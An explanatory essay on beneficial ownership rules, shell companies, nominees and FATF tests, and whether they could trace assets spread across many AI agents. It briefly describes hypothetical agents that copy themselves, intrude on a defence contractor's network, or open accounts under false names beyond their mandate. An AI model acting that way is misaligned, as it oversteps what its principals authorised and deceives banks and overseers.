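# Beneficial ownership transparency as a precedent for tracing assets held through AI agents

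## What is a beneficial owner, and what has it to do with AI agents?

A beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, trust or asset, regardless of whose name is on the official papers. Companies can own property and other companies, so a search of the records may end at a firm rather than a person. Since 2003 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has required countries to make beneficial owners identifiable. A similar difficulty now arises with AI agents, which can make payments and strike deals with little human direction.

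### A flat held through two companies

Suppose the land register lists the owner of a flat as a company, Elm Court Ltd. Elm Court's only shareholder is Halcyon Holdings, a company formed abroad, and Halcyon's only listed shareholder is a lawyer. The lawyer's client provided all the money, tells the lawyer how to vote the shares, and has the keys to the flat.

Every entry in those records is true. The arrangement rests on separate legal personality, the rule that a company is a person in law, able to own things, sign contracts and be sued. Elm Court owns the flat, while Halcyon owns shares in Elm Court but no part of the flat. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, settled this rule in English law in 1897, in a case about a bootmaker, Aron Salomon. Salomon had turned his business into a company and held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and children held the other six. When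 the company failed, two lower courts held him liable for its debts. The Lords unanimously reversed them, because the family had formed the company as the statute required and the debts were therefore the company's. The rule can also hurt an owner. In 1925 the same court rejected a landowner's insurance claim for burned timber because he had sold the timber to a company he wholly owned but had insured it in his own name.

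Salomon's case also depended on limited liability, under which shareholders can lose no more than they put into a company. If Elm Court cannot pay a repair bill, the builder can pursue Elm Court's assets but cannot make Halcyon, the lawyer or the client pay.

The legal owner of something is the person or company recorded as holding it. Elm Court legally owns the flat, Halcyon legally owns Elm Court's shares, and the lawyer legally owns Halcyon's shares. The client is the beneficial owner. In *Unmasking Control*, a guide from the International Monetary Fund, Berkhout and Fernando (2022) stress that only a human being can be a beneficial owner, and that one company may have several. Often the legal owner is also the beneficial owner. Andres Knobel, a researcher at the campaign group Tax Justice Network, gives the example of an artisan who sells shoes in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability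 and company ownership* (2025). If the artisan forms a company and holds the shares personally, the ordinary company register already gives the right name. If another company holds the shares, the legal owner and the beneficial owner are different.

Ownership and control can also lie with different people. Berkhout and Fernando give the example of a lender who directs a company through the terms of a loan without holding any shares. If the client had only paid for the flat and a brother had instructed the lawyer, the brother would be the controller, meaning the person who decides what happens to an asset, whether or not they own it. Legal definitions of a beneficial owner therefore cover control as well as shareholding.

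Halcyon is a shell company, meaning that it has no significant business or staff of its own. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group (the international network of financial intelligence units), defines shell companies more narrowly, also excluding those with significant assets. Read literally, this definition would leave out a company that exists only to hold one expensive flat, although such companies raise the same problem.

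The lawyer is a nominee, someone who holds shares or a directorship on another person's instructions. FATF added a definition of nominees to its standards only in 2022, along with the term "nominator" for the person who instructs them. The client could instead have used a trust, in which a settlor hands assets to a trustee, who becomes their legal owner and must manage them for the beneficiaries. Unlike a nominee, a trustee may have real decisions to make under the terms of the trust, and some settlors keep a say over who benefits, so it can be hard to identify one person as the owner behind a trust. Many trusts also don't have to be registered, so there may be no public record to start from.

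### Why governments want the name, and why an owner may not want to give it

Nominees, shell companies and trusts are lawful in most countries, but governments worry about how some clients use them. A drug dealer who buys the flat through Elm Court has turned cash into an asset with respectable paperwork, and the police cannot seize it until they can tie it to the dealer. A minister who bought it with a bribe can leave it off a declaration of assets. A landlord who hides behind the two companies may pay no tax on the rent. An order to freeze a sanctioned person's property is of little use to a bank or land registry that knows the owner only as Elm Court Ltd. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) lists organised criminals, the corrupt and sanctions evaders as the people FATF's tightened rules are meant to stop.

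A British case resembles the example of the flat. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes how investigators confirmed who was behind a company that held expensive London property. They used an arrangement under which Britain's Overseas Territories and Crown Dependencies, several of them large offshore centres, hand over company ownership information within 24 hours. This information helped them meet the conditions for Britain's first unexplained wealth order, in a case worth about £25 million. Such a court order makes a person explain how they could afford a property.

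Companies and nominees appear often in known cases of corruption and concealment. Berkhout and Fernando cite a World Bank and United Nations review of 150 cases of grand corruption, 128 of which involved the misuse of companies. FATF and Egmont Group found nominees in a large majority of the 106 concealment cases they studied. Because both studies looked only at known wrongdoing, they are good evidence that criminals find companies and nominees useful, but they do not show what share of companies or nominees serve a criminal purpose.

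Many owners have lawful reasons for discretion. A person who has left a violent partner may not want a home address in a public database. A rich family may fear kidnapping, and a developer buying up a street plot by plot will pay more once the sellers learn there is only one buyer. These owners mostly want privacy from neighbours, rivals and strangers, which is compatible with telling a tax office or the police. Much of the argument is therefore about who may see the data. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against opening ownership data to the whole public, but it accepted, as U4 notes, that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in seeing it. This compromise works less well for an owner whose own government is the threat, such as a dissident with savings abroad.

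### A thousand agents and forty accounts

Suppose one person runs 1,000 AI agents that spend money through a total of 40 accounts. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as payments or contracts, with little step-by-step direction from a human. The operator is the person or company that sets an agent running and can change or stop it. An account is any facility that holds money and releases it on instruction, whether at a bank, at a payment company or in a crypto-asset wallet.

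Suppose the agents buy and resell unsold hotel rooms. Some of the accounts are in the operator's own name, some belong to a company the operator formed, and the rest are in the names of friends who agreed to lend theirs. On average, 25 agents share each account. A hotel that takes a booking can see the account holder's name and whatever name the agent gave, but not that the last 30 bookings, from six different accounts, all go back to one person.

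The number of agents is plausible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the maker of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, as saying that the model could direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task.

To trace the flat to its controller, an investigator goes from the land register to the company register, then to Halcyon's list of shareholders abroad, then to the lawyer's file on the client. There is one asset and one path, and at each step somebody ought to have a record of the next name, though they may be slow to answer or may lie. Tracing the agents' controller takes more steps. An investigator who starts from one suspicious payment has to establish which of the 25 agents on the account made it, and then who operated that agent, which identifies the controller of that payment. To find the controller of the whole business, the investigator must also notice that the 40 accounts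 belong together, although each might pass for a small trader's.

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, call the link between an AI system's action and a human principal "thin identity", and they compare it to the customer checks that banks already make. To show why the link can be hard to establish, they invent a case set in 2030. A householder does nothing worse than tap "Yes" to let an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because somebody's agent has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to having run the one that approved the connection.

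For both the flat and the hotel business, the person named on the record may not be the person in charge. A friend who lends the operator an account does what the lawyer does for the client. Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025) similarly says that using AI to invent a false identity and registering a company under it is not very different from using a nominee, except that a bank or registry now has to spot a nominee who does not exist. Arbel and colleagues also compare multiplying agents to stacking subsidiaries on subsidiaries.

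Governments have spent more than twenty years learning to identify the people who ultimately own or control companies, with uneven success. The same methods might let them trace assets spread over many AI agents or accounts to one controller, but agents differ from companies in three ways that could affect whether the methods work.

### Cheap copies, no legal standing, and decisions that nobody made

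Copying an agent takes almost no money or effort. Forming a company takes a form, a fee and some waiting, though ACAMS Today reports that online incorporation in Estonia takes under two hours. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. The figure is rhetorical, but it is hard to dispute that copying an agent is easier. Copies can also merge or disappear. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the question of whose legal obligations would survive if two AI systems merged. Company law has rules for this when companies merge, but nobody has yet had to settle it for software. Accounts, however, are harder to multiply than agents. The hotel trader has 1,000 agents but only 40 accounts, and a bank that does its job will have asked for a name before opening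 each one. If tracing works at all, it may work through the accounts.

An agent is also not a legal owner today. It can start a payment, but the money belongs to some person or company. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), agents have no legal status of their own, so they cannot use ordinary financial services or enter into binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor them. Company law creates a similar barrier. The British form for creating a company requires a name and address for every initial shareholder, and as ACAMS Today points out, an agent has no official way to acquire either.

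This makes tracing simpler in one way than it was for the flat, because an agent, unlike Halcyon, cannot be a link in a chain of ownership. But tracing is also harder, because a company has to be registered to exist and an agent does not. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that the identity and registration systems that markets rely on for people do not yet exist for agents. Late registration would only partly fill the gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an agent registered after the fact has no record of who authorised its earlier actions. The law might also change to let agents own assets. Some scholars propose legal personhood for AI agents, and there is an ongoing dispute over whether a company run by AI should need a named human behind it.

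Agents also differ from the lawyer in who makes the decisions. The lawyer votes Halcyon's shares as the client directs, so a person has chosen each vote. An agent given a broad goal works out the steps for itself, and Arbel and colleagues argue that humans do not think of, review or approve many of those steps. Knobel's example in ACAMS Today is an agent told to design the most appealing shoe. To test the shoe's appeal, the agent starts selling it, and to do that it buys a dormant company and opens a bank account under a false name. The person who typed the request may know nothing about the company. Agents may also create further agents that nobody asked for. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that no one would own these new agents. Fagan disagrees and would use ordinary property law to assign them an owner, partly because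 ownerless agents would pay no tax and could undercut agents that do. The same tax advantage would give an owner a reason to deliberately lose the records of ownership.

How much this matters depends on what counts as control. Tax Justice Network contrasts two cases. If a person writes a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, that person has made the decisions in advance and is plainly in control. If a founder with no technical knowledge pays for an AI system that runs a company in ways even its developers cannot predict, the founder may well own the company, but it is hard to say that they control its decisions. The hotel trader, who chose none of the individual rooms but can stop all 1,000 agents at any time, falls somewhere between the two. FATF's definition of a beneficial owner includes anyone with "ultimate effective control" over a company. That phrase might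 cover a person who can switch an agent off without knowing what it has bought, but its drafters had people and companies in mind.

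## How do shell companies and nominees hide the person in control?

Owners usually hide by using another company, a hired nominee or a private agreement to keep their names out of public records, and they seldom need forged documents. Some evidence of the connection nearly always survives, because the owner needs a way to prove control, but often the person who holds it is someone investigators cannot easily find or compel to talk.

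### Chains of companies and hired names

In the earlier example, Elm Court Ltd owned the flat and a foreign company, Halcyon Holdings, owned Elm Court. *The Puppet Masters* (Van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues, 2011), a study for the World Bank and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, reports that nearly all company registries hold a company's name, address, founding documents and directors. Many also list shareholders, but registries mostly store what companies tell them and rarely check it. Elm Court's registry can therefore give an investigator Halcyon's name, but not the names of Halcyon's shareholders. That list is abroad, at a registry or with the formation agent, a business that sets up companies and often handles their paperwork afterwards.

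If the agent runs Halcyon from a third country, the investigator must send one request to the country where Halcyon was formed and another to the country where the agent works. U4 notes that such requests can take a long time. Each company added to the chain adds at least one more record to find, perhaps under another legal system. A lawyer who holds the file may also refuse to hand it over, citing legal privilege.

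A shell company also leaves few other traces. It may have only an address, whereas an ordinary business has suppliers, advertisements, staff to interview, and accounts that an investigator can compare with those of its competitors. In 2002 Kenya's government asked for bids to replace its passport printing system, and a French firm offered to do the work for €6 million. The government instead signed a €31.89 million contract with Anglo-Leasing and Finance Ltd, an unknown British shell company with a post office box in Liverpool, which proposed to subcontract the work to the same French firm. Whistle-blowers alleged that senior politicians planned to pocket the difference, but investigators could not find out who controlled Anglo-Leasing.

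Using a nominee, such as the lawyer who held Halcyon's shares, is risky for the client. Berkhout and Fernando note that a nominee shareholder may also collect the client's dividends, so a dishonest one could keep both the shares and the money. A nominee director could start to make their own decisions. Clients usually protect themselves with private documents. In a declaration of trust, the nominee shareholder acknowledges holding the shares for the client. A power of attorney lets the client sign for the company or operate its bank account. A nominee director may also give the client a signed, undated letter of resignation.

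Nobody normally has to file these papers with the company registry. The client and the nominee keep copies, the formation agent may also have copies, and a bank should have any power of attorney over the account. These are the documents an investigator most wants to find, and the client has good reason to keep them, because destroying them all would leave the client with little protection against a dishonest nominee.

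The nominee may know very little. *Global Shell Games*, a 2014 book by Findley, Nielson and Sharman on the trade in shell companies, describes a prosecution connected with the GT Group, a New Zealand company formation business. A court convicted a woman of 74 counts of giving a false address, then quickly released her when it became clear that she knew of no other crimes. The GT Group had also formed companies that laundered money for Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, but apart from the false addresses, its conduct was legal in New Zealand at the time.

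Some countries let one company serve as a director of another, so the registry may not name any person, even a hired one. In the early 1990s Citibank set up a company called Trocca Ltd to hold the assets of Raul Salinas, whose brother was then president of Mexico. Three Panamanian companies formed Trocca's board, and a Cayman Islands company was a principal shareholder. To find a person behind a corporate director, an investigator has to look up that company's directors in its own registry, and may find more companies there. In the Salinas case, investigators could identify the client more directly through Citibank, which knew who he was.

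### Ready-made companies, bearer shares and trusts

All four companies that Citibank placed around Trocca were shelf companies, which a formation agent sets up, leaves dormant and later sells. The Panamanian ones dated from 1979, well over a decade before Trocca existed. When an agent sells a shelf company, the stand-in shareholders transfer their shares to the buyer, and the directors either resign or stay on as nominees. The buyer gets a company with a history unrelated to them, and if nobody registers the transfer, the public record does not change.

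When an agent sells a shelf company, the agent's sales file may be the only record of the buyer. A US Justice Department official told the Senate in 2009 that investigations often ended with an agent who had sold the company long before and kept no record of the purchaser. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues could identify shelf companies in only six of their corruption cases, but note that a shelf company sold within months of its formation is hard to tell from one made to order.

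Even the company itself may not know who owns it if it has issued bearer shares. These shares belong to whoever physically holds the certificate, so an owner can sell the company by handing the certificate over. *The Puppet Masters* describes a test of how easily such a company can be set up, in which a British formation agent created an English company called André Pascal Enterprises. The agent first registered itself as the shareholder, then issued certificates to bearer and removed its own name from the share register without entering another. It also supplied a nominee director and a nominee secretary. It asked for no identification, and the process took less than a day.

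Bearer shares also let the people around a company truthfully deny knowing who owns it. In a case about money stolen from the Zambian government, British regulators asked a London solicitor about a British Virgin Islands company he had set up, which had bought property in Belgium. He answered that he had "no idea" whether the presumed owner or somebody else held the shares. An appeal court later found that the evidence showed negligence, not dishonesty. Many countries have responded by making owners register bearer shares or deposit them with a custodian, whose file identifies the holder. By 2011 most banks refused companies whose bearer shares could still circulate freely. Such shares appeared in only about 1% of the cases in *The Puppet Masters*, although investigators in Latin America and the Caribbean said they still came across them.

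In principle, a settlor who puts assets into a trust gives up control of them, but many countries' laws let the settlor serve as a co-trustee, or as a "protector" who can veto the trustee's decisions or replace the trustee. Someone else can also supply the money without appearing in any of the trust's papers. In 2001 Diepreye Alamieyeseigha, a Nigerian state governor, set up a trust in the Bahamas for himself and his family. He later argued that he had not needed to declare a London bank account because he held it as a trustee for his wife and children. That would have made him the settlor, the trustee and a beneficiary, an arrangement that Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues call "a trust in name only". A Bahamian company belonging to the trust ended up with bonds bought with suspect deposits to the account.

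The main record of a trust is its deed, which the trustee keeps. Whether the deed helps investigators depends largely on where the trustee works. In one study, an investigator from a country that regulates trustees and routinely gets information from them said that finding a trust in a case meant "you've hit the jackpot". Investigators elsewhere said trusts were such an obstacle that prosecutors tended to leave them out of the charges.

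### How common are these devices?

*The Puppet Masters* is the source of the earlier figure that companies featured in 128 of 150 grand corruption cases. The researchers began with 213 investigations from 80 countries. They looked for schemes since 1980 that involved a senior official, or someone with similar influence, and generally more than $1 million. They kept the 150 in which they found a company, trust or other legal vehicle that had helped hide an owner. Of the 128 cases with companies, more than half involved a shell company. About one scheme in seven misused a business with real operations, whose ordinary income can disguise a bribe, and trusts appeared in about 15%.

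These proportions describe how the known schemes worked, but they don't measure the rate of abuse. All 150 cases involve a legal vehicle because the researchers excluded those that did not. The figures also don't show that 70% of grand corruption (150 of 213 cases) depends on such vehicles. Some of the discarded cases may have used a company that nobody found, and the researchers dropped several famous scandals because they could not get the details. The sample also omits schemes that were never detected, where concealment worked best. The figures for trusts are probably too low if prosecutors avoid mentioning trusts.

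Known cases also cannot be used to estimate what share of all companies serve a criminal purpose. Of the 817 legal vehicles in the 150 cases, 102 came from the United States, 91 from the British Virgin Islands and 50 from Panama. The United States may lead partly because American and British courts had heard many of the cases and the researchers relied heavily on documents in English.

### Asking for an anonymous company

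Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily people can get untraceable companies by asking for them. They first reported the experiment in a 2012 paper, *Global Shell Games*, and later in a book of the same name. Using Google searches, they compiled a list of 3,773 formation agents and law firms in 182 countries, 1,785 of them in the United States. They sent 7,466 emails in the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company in order to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent needed.

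The researchers randomly assigned versions of the email to agents so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. The baseline customer came from one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. A riskier customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. Another was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a profile that international guidance treated as a sign of possible terrorist financing. In other versions, the baseline customer mentioned FATF's identification rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

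An agent passed if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of an official photo ID, partly passed if it asked for weaker proof, such as an ordinary scan, and failed if it offered a company without any identification. In 48% of replies, the agent did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. One agent had answered an earlier inquiry about confidentiality with "no information is taken, so none can be given".

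About half of the emails in the international sample and 77% of those in the separate American sample got no answer. To check whether some agents were quietly turning away a suspicious customer, the researchers wrote again under another name to those who had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that email too, so most of the silence probably had little to do with risk.

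The researchers also calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company without requiring identification. They called this the "Dodgy Shopping Count", and a higher number means anonymous companies are harder to get. Unlike the percentages of replies, it treats unanswered emails as failures.

| Version of the email | International sample | US sample |
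|---|---|---|
| Baseline customer | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorist financing risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Mentions penalties (US version: tax authority enforcement) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Offers to pay extra | 16.6 | not sent |

FATF's rules call for a "risk-based approach", under which riskier customers should face closer checks. But the apparently corrupt official was almost exactly as likely to be offered an anonymous company as the Swedish consultant. Agents were warier of the possible terrorist financier, but some still offered an anonymous company. Telling agents about the rule made no clear difference, which suggests ignorance was not the main problem. Mentioning the tax authority did make American agents more careful.

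The effect of offering extra money is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Only 14.2% of the agents who received the offer asked for certified identification, compared with 18.9% for the baseline, and the researchers concluded that some agents would break the rules for money. But the share offering a company with no identification also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. The extra money may have deterred some agents.

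The most surprising result was that anonymous companies were hardest to buy in tax havens. Customers had to approach about 25 agents there for each anonymous offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without identification. In the American sample, 41.5% of replies offered one, and only 10 of the 1,722 agents asked for notarised documents. Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, whose agents were the most likely to sell to foreigners, were among the worst states at requiring identification.

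A later analysis of the international experiment partly changes this ranking. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, counted every reply that fell short of the full standard, including those that asked only for weak identification. On that measure tax havens still did best, with 35.5% of replies falling short, but developing countries (55.6%) did no better than OECD countries (51.2%). The havens' good record is therefore the firmer finding. Allred and colleagues suggest that havens comply because they depend on the incorporation business, which an international blacklisting could ruin. Regulation probably matters too. Several countries that regulated formation agents had near-perfect records in the experiment, while the United States did not license them at all.

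An agent that offers a company by email might still ask for a passport before completing the sale. In an earlier study, Sharman followed 45 agents' offers to the final step and bought three companies in his own name, and none of the agents changed its requirements along the way. The experiment could understate the problem, because its sample left out agents too discreet to appear in an internet search, who may well be laxer. The researchers defended deceiving the agents on the grounds that a reply took only three to five minutes and that nobody could have learned the truth by asking openly. They bought no companies in the main experiment and destroyed the information that identified individual agents.

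Allred and colleagues found that countries' official grades for compliance with FATF's rules barely predicted how the agents behaved. Grades for the rule on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in behaviour, and grades for two rules on customer checks explained almost none.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that the share of approaches that produced an anonymous offer rose from 8.7% to 10%, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. They call their conclusions tentative because the two rounds used different lists of agents, but the results make a large improvement seem unlikely.

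An anonymous company is of limited use without a bank account, so a careful bank could still catch what the formation agent missed. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, tested this by asking internationally connected banks around the world to open accounts for a range of shell companies. Some of the companies looked innocuous, while others suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion. The banks treated them much the same, and the amount of money on offer made no difference. The researchers suspect that banks follow fixed routines with little thought for the particular customer.

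### What a hidden company costs

Hiding the person in control was cheap when researchers last collected detailed prices. In 2011 formation agents charged between $800 and $6,000 to set up an anonymous shell company, and slightly less for each following year. The price depended partly on whether they supplied nominees. André Pascal Enterprises, with its bearer certificates and two nominees, cost £515.95. A shelf company up to five years old cost roughly $1,000 per year of age, and one older than ten years could cost $35,000. In *Global Shell Games*, an American agent offered to form a company anonymously for an extra $25.

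A chain of three companies would have cost $18,000 in its first year at the highest of the 2011 formation prices. In *The Puppet Masters*, 135 of the 150 schemes involved at least $1 million, so the chain would have cost less than 2% of the proceeds in those cases. The owner can add another company within days, while an investigator may need months to trace ownership through it. If the police get close, the owner can abandon the company and form another.

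Buyers also benefit from being able to contact many agents with little effort. In the international sample, 8.4% of approaches produced an offer of an anonymous company. If each email has that chance of success, someone who writes to 30 agents has a 93% chance of at least one such offer. The buyer needs only one agent who breaks the rules, so a country where most agents obey them may still be a reliable source of untraceable companies.

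The agents have little to lose. They collect their fee at the start, and if the company later harms somebody, the victims will normally sue the company or its owner. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues contrast agents with professional trustees, who can be sued over the assets they hold and therefore tend to ask more questions about where the money came from.

Higher formation fees would be a poor remedy because most shell companies are lawful. Businesses use them to hold family property, run joint ventures or carry out mergers. A fee of a few thousand dollars would deter a small trader more than a minister hiding a million-dollar bribe. Under an identity check, an honest owner has to provide little more than a certified copy of a passport, while a dishonest one has to forge a document, find a careless agent or hire a nominee.

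Nominees can be much more expensive than companies. A Florida agent who suspected one of the invented consultants of financing terrorism wrote that lending a name and setting up bank accounts would cost at least $5,000 a month. A nominee can also talk to the police or run off with the assets. An AI agent might fill in formation papers for hundreds of companies at almost no cost, but it could face the same expense for nominees. ACAMS Today suggests that an AI agent unable to register a company remotely might hire a nominee to appear in person, which would give an investigator at least one human to question.

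## How do the FATF standards decide who the beneficial owner is?

The FATF standards set out three steps for finding the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. A bank first looks for anyone who owns a large enough share of the company, then for anyone who controls it by other means. If the bank finds nobody, it records a senior manager instead. Governments must make sure that accurate ownership information exists and that their authorities can get it quickly. FATF grades them on both.

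FATF publishes 40 Recommendations, which more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to implementing, but it cannot pass laws. Because legal systems differ, FATF accepts that countries will adapt the measures to their own circumstances, so the same person can be a beneficial owner in one country and not in another. FATF made the main revisions to the ownership rules in 2022 and 2023. The change to the standards that FATF (2026) announced in June concerned sanctions and humanitarian aid.

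### Ownership, control and the senior manager

FATF wrote the three steps for customer due diligence, the checks that gatekeepers make on a customer's identity and ownership. Gatekeepers are businesses, such as banks, notaries and formation agents, that are legally required to identify their customers.

The gatekeeper first applies the ownership test, looking for any person with a "controlling ownership interest" in the company. Countries may define this interest as a percentage of the shares. Since the 2022 revision, they must base the percentage on their own risk assessment and may not set it above 25%.

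The gatekeeper applies the control test next if nobody's stake is large enough, or if it doubts that the person with the stake is the real owner. The test covers anyone who directs the company by means other than shareholding. Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022) lists means including voting rights, a power of attorney, and convertible stock, which the holder can exchange for shares.

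In the example of the flat, the ownership test leads to the lawyer. A careful bank would notice that somebody else had provided the money, which is a reason for doubt, and the control test would then lead to the client. A bank that had no doubts would stop at the ownership test and wrongly identify the lawyer as the beneficial owner.

Taking the tests in this order can also hide a controller when nobody has used a nominee. Suppose Ana's brother openly holds 30% of a company and many small investors hold the rest. Ana has no shares, but she lent the company most of its money and decides what it buys. A bank applying the ownership test would identify the brother. Unless something made it doubt that he was the beneficial owner, the order of the tests would give it no reason to look for Ana.

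British law avoids this problem by counting anyone who meets any one of several conditions. Under the Companies Act 2006, a person qualifies by holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, by having the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or by exercising "significant influence or control" in some other way. The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in 2024 and due to apply from July 2027, likewise requires companies and gatekeepers to look for control even if they have already found an owner.

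If neither test finds anyone, the gatekeeper identifies the senior managing official, such as the chief executive. This person may own nothing and may take orders from somebody else. FATF's glossary, which Tax Justice Network reproduces, says this step "does not amend or supersede the definition of who the beneficial owner is" and only sets out what gatekeepers should do when they cannot identify one.

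Naming the chief executive is sensible for a large company with thousands of small shareholders, because nobody owns or controls enough of it to qualify and the authorities can at least question the chief executive. But a person who wants to hide their ownership can produce the same result by splitting the shares among enough nominees and hiring a director. If a register then lists the director as the beneficial owner, its users cannot tell whether the company has no dominant owner or a hidden one.

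Countries differ in how clearly they distinguish a beneficial owner from a senior manager named because no owner was found. The EU's existing directive includes senior managers in its definition of a beneficial owner, as a last resort. The new regulation requires a company that finds no beneficial owner to say so, explain why, and give its senior managers' details separately. A British company with nobody to register must also report this. British banks may still treat a senior manager as the beneficial owner, but only after exhausting all possible means of finding the real one.

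When nobody qualifies as an owner or controller, Tax Justice Network proposes going further than the FATF and tracing at least the 20 largest shareholders or controllers to a human being. It has also campaigned for a benefit test, which would count people who receive a company's gains as beneficial owners even if they neither own nor control it.

### Sixty per cent of forty per cent

The result of the ownership test depends on how one measures a stake held through another company. Suppose Ana owns 60% of company A, and A owns 40% of a target company. The ownership threshold is 25%.

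Ana's share of the target can be worked out by multiplying the two stakes:

60% × 40% = 24%

Ana falls just short of the threshold on this method. The figure is a fair measure of her economic interest, because if the target paid out £100 in dividends and A passed on its share, Ana would receive £24.

But Ana controls A, so she decides how A votes all of its shares in the target. A different method therefore attributes A's whole stake to her, which gives her 40% and makes her a beneficial owner. This method measures her power better. A 40% block may be enough to decide most votes if no other shareholder is nearly as large.

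The difference grows with the length of the chain. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, controls all three, but multiplying the percentages gives them only 13.3% of the third. An owner who knows that a country relies on multiplication can fall below the threshold by adding companies and bringing in minority investors, without giving up control.

Attribution can also miss people. Suppose A instead owns 70% of the target, and Ben owns the 40% of A that Ana does not own. Ben is entitled to 28% of the target's dividends, but because he does not control A, attribution assigns him none of A's stake.

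| Structure | Share by multiplication | Share by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 60% of A, which has 40% of the target | 24% | 40% |
| Ana has 51% of A, A has 51% of B, and B has 51% of the target | 13.3% | 51% |
| Ben has 40% of A, which has 70% of the target | 28% | 0% |

FATF lets a country use either formula, multiplying or attributing, or combine the two, as long as its rules identify the people who ultimately own or control the company.

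Britain uses attribution, so a person indirectly holds the shares that a company owns if they have a majority stake in that company. A majority stake can mean most of the votes or a right to exercise dominant influence. In a longer chain, the person needs a majority stake in the first company, which needs one in the next, and so on down to the company that holds the shares. Ana therefore counts as holding 40% of the target in the first example and 51% in the second, while Ben has no indirect holding.

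The EU's existing directive also looks at control. It treats a stake of more than 25% as a sign of indirect ownership if a person controls the company that holds it, so Ana qualifies through A's 40% stake. The new EU regulation calculates ownership by multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding the results if a person has several chains. This gives Ben 28%, which is above the threshold, but Ana only 24%. Ana still qualifies under a further rule for structures that mix ownership and control, which also counts a person as a beneficial owner if they control a company with a large enough direct stake in the target.

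It also matters whether a holding of exactly the threshold percentage counts. FATF's example is a person who owns "more than" a certain percentage. The British test is also more than 25%, and the EU's existing directive uses 25% plus one share. The new EU regulation changes this to 25% or more, which is also the US test. Four siblings who each own exactly a quarter of a family company will all meet the new EU ownership test, although none of them meets the British one.

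### Four nominees and a closed loop

Neither method of calculation helps if the recorded shareholdings are misleading. Suppose four nominees each hold 20% of a company for Ana, and an unconnected investor owns the remaining 20%. Nobody appears to hold 25%, so a bank that believes the share register will find no owner by either method. If the bank also fails to identify Ana through the control test, it will record the director, whom Ana may have hired.

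The Companies Act treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person the nominee holds them for, so Ana has 80%. It also combines the holdings of people who have agreed to use their voting rights together. But nobody can apply these rules until someone discovers the arrangement, and the evidence is usually in private papers.

Lowering the threshold makes this kind of splitting harder. If the threshold covers stakes of 25% or more, an owner needs at least five nominees to hide a whole company; if it covers stakes of 10% or more, the owner needs at least eleven. But many ordinary minority shareholders must then be registered and checked, although they control nothing. Under Tax Justice Network's proposal to trace the 20 largest shareholders, Ana's four nominees would all appear in the records, however small their stakes, and investigators could ask each of them who had paid for the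 shares.

The person in the earlier example who spread a hotel business over 40 accounts used a similar technique, making each account look like a small trader's. The ownership test would help little there, because an account in a friend's name has no shares to add up. But FATF's definition also covers the person on whose behalf somebody carries out a transaction, so the friend's bank should ask whose money it is once it suspects that the friend is acting for someone else.

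Ownership can also be circular, with no human in the chain. Tax Justice Network gives the example of a man called John, who sets up Company A. Company A then sets up Company B and owns all of it. John then transfers his shares in A to B. The two companies now own each other, so an investigator who follows the shares never reaches John.

We cannot work out who owns these companies by calculating shares. Let *x* be John's ultimate share of A. Since A owns all of B, his share of B is also *x*. Since B owns all of A, his share of A equals his share of B. This gives *x* = *x*, which is true for any value of *x*.

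Suppose John had kept 10% of A and transferred only 90% to B. His ultimate share would then be his own 10% plus 90% of whatever he ultimately owns of B:

*x* = 10% + 0.9*x*, so *x* = 100%

This makes sense, because no other human has a stake in either company. But someone who read only A's list of shareholders would see John at 10%. Tracing his shares once around the loop adds 9%, for a total of 19%. A second trip adds 8.1%, which takes him over 25%, so software that stops after one trip would miss him.

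The control test deals with both versions more easily. In Tax Justice Network's example, John still manages the companies' bank accounts, signs their contracts and makes the key decisions, so he is the beneficial owner even without any shares. Tax Justice Network writes that such loops have been very easy to build for years, although some countries restrict them. British law, for example, generally bars a subsidiary from holding shares in its parent. Where a loop exists, the useful evidence is the bank's list of authorised signatories and the signatures on contracts, which a share register does not contain.

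### What countries must do about companies

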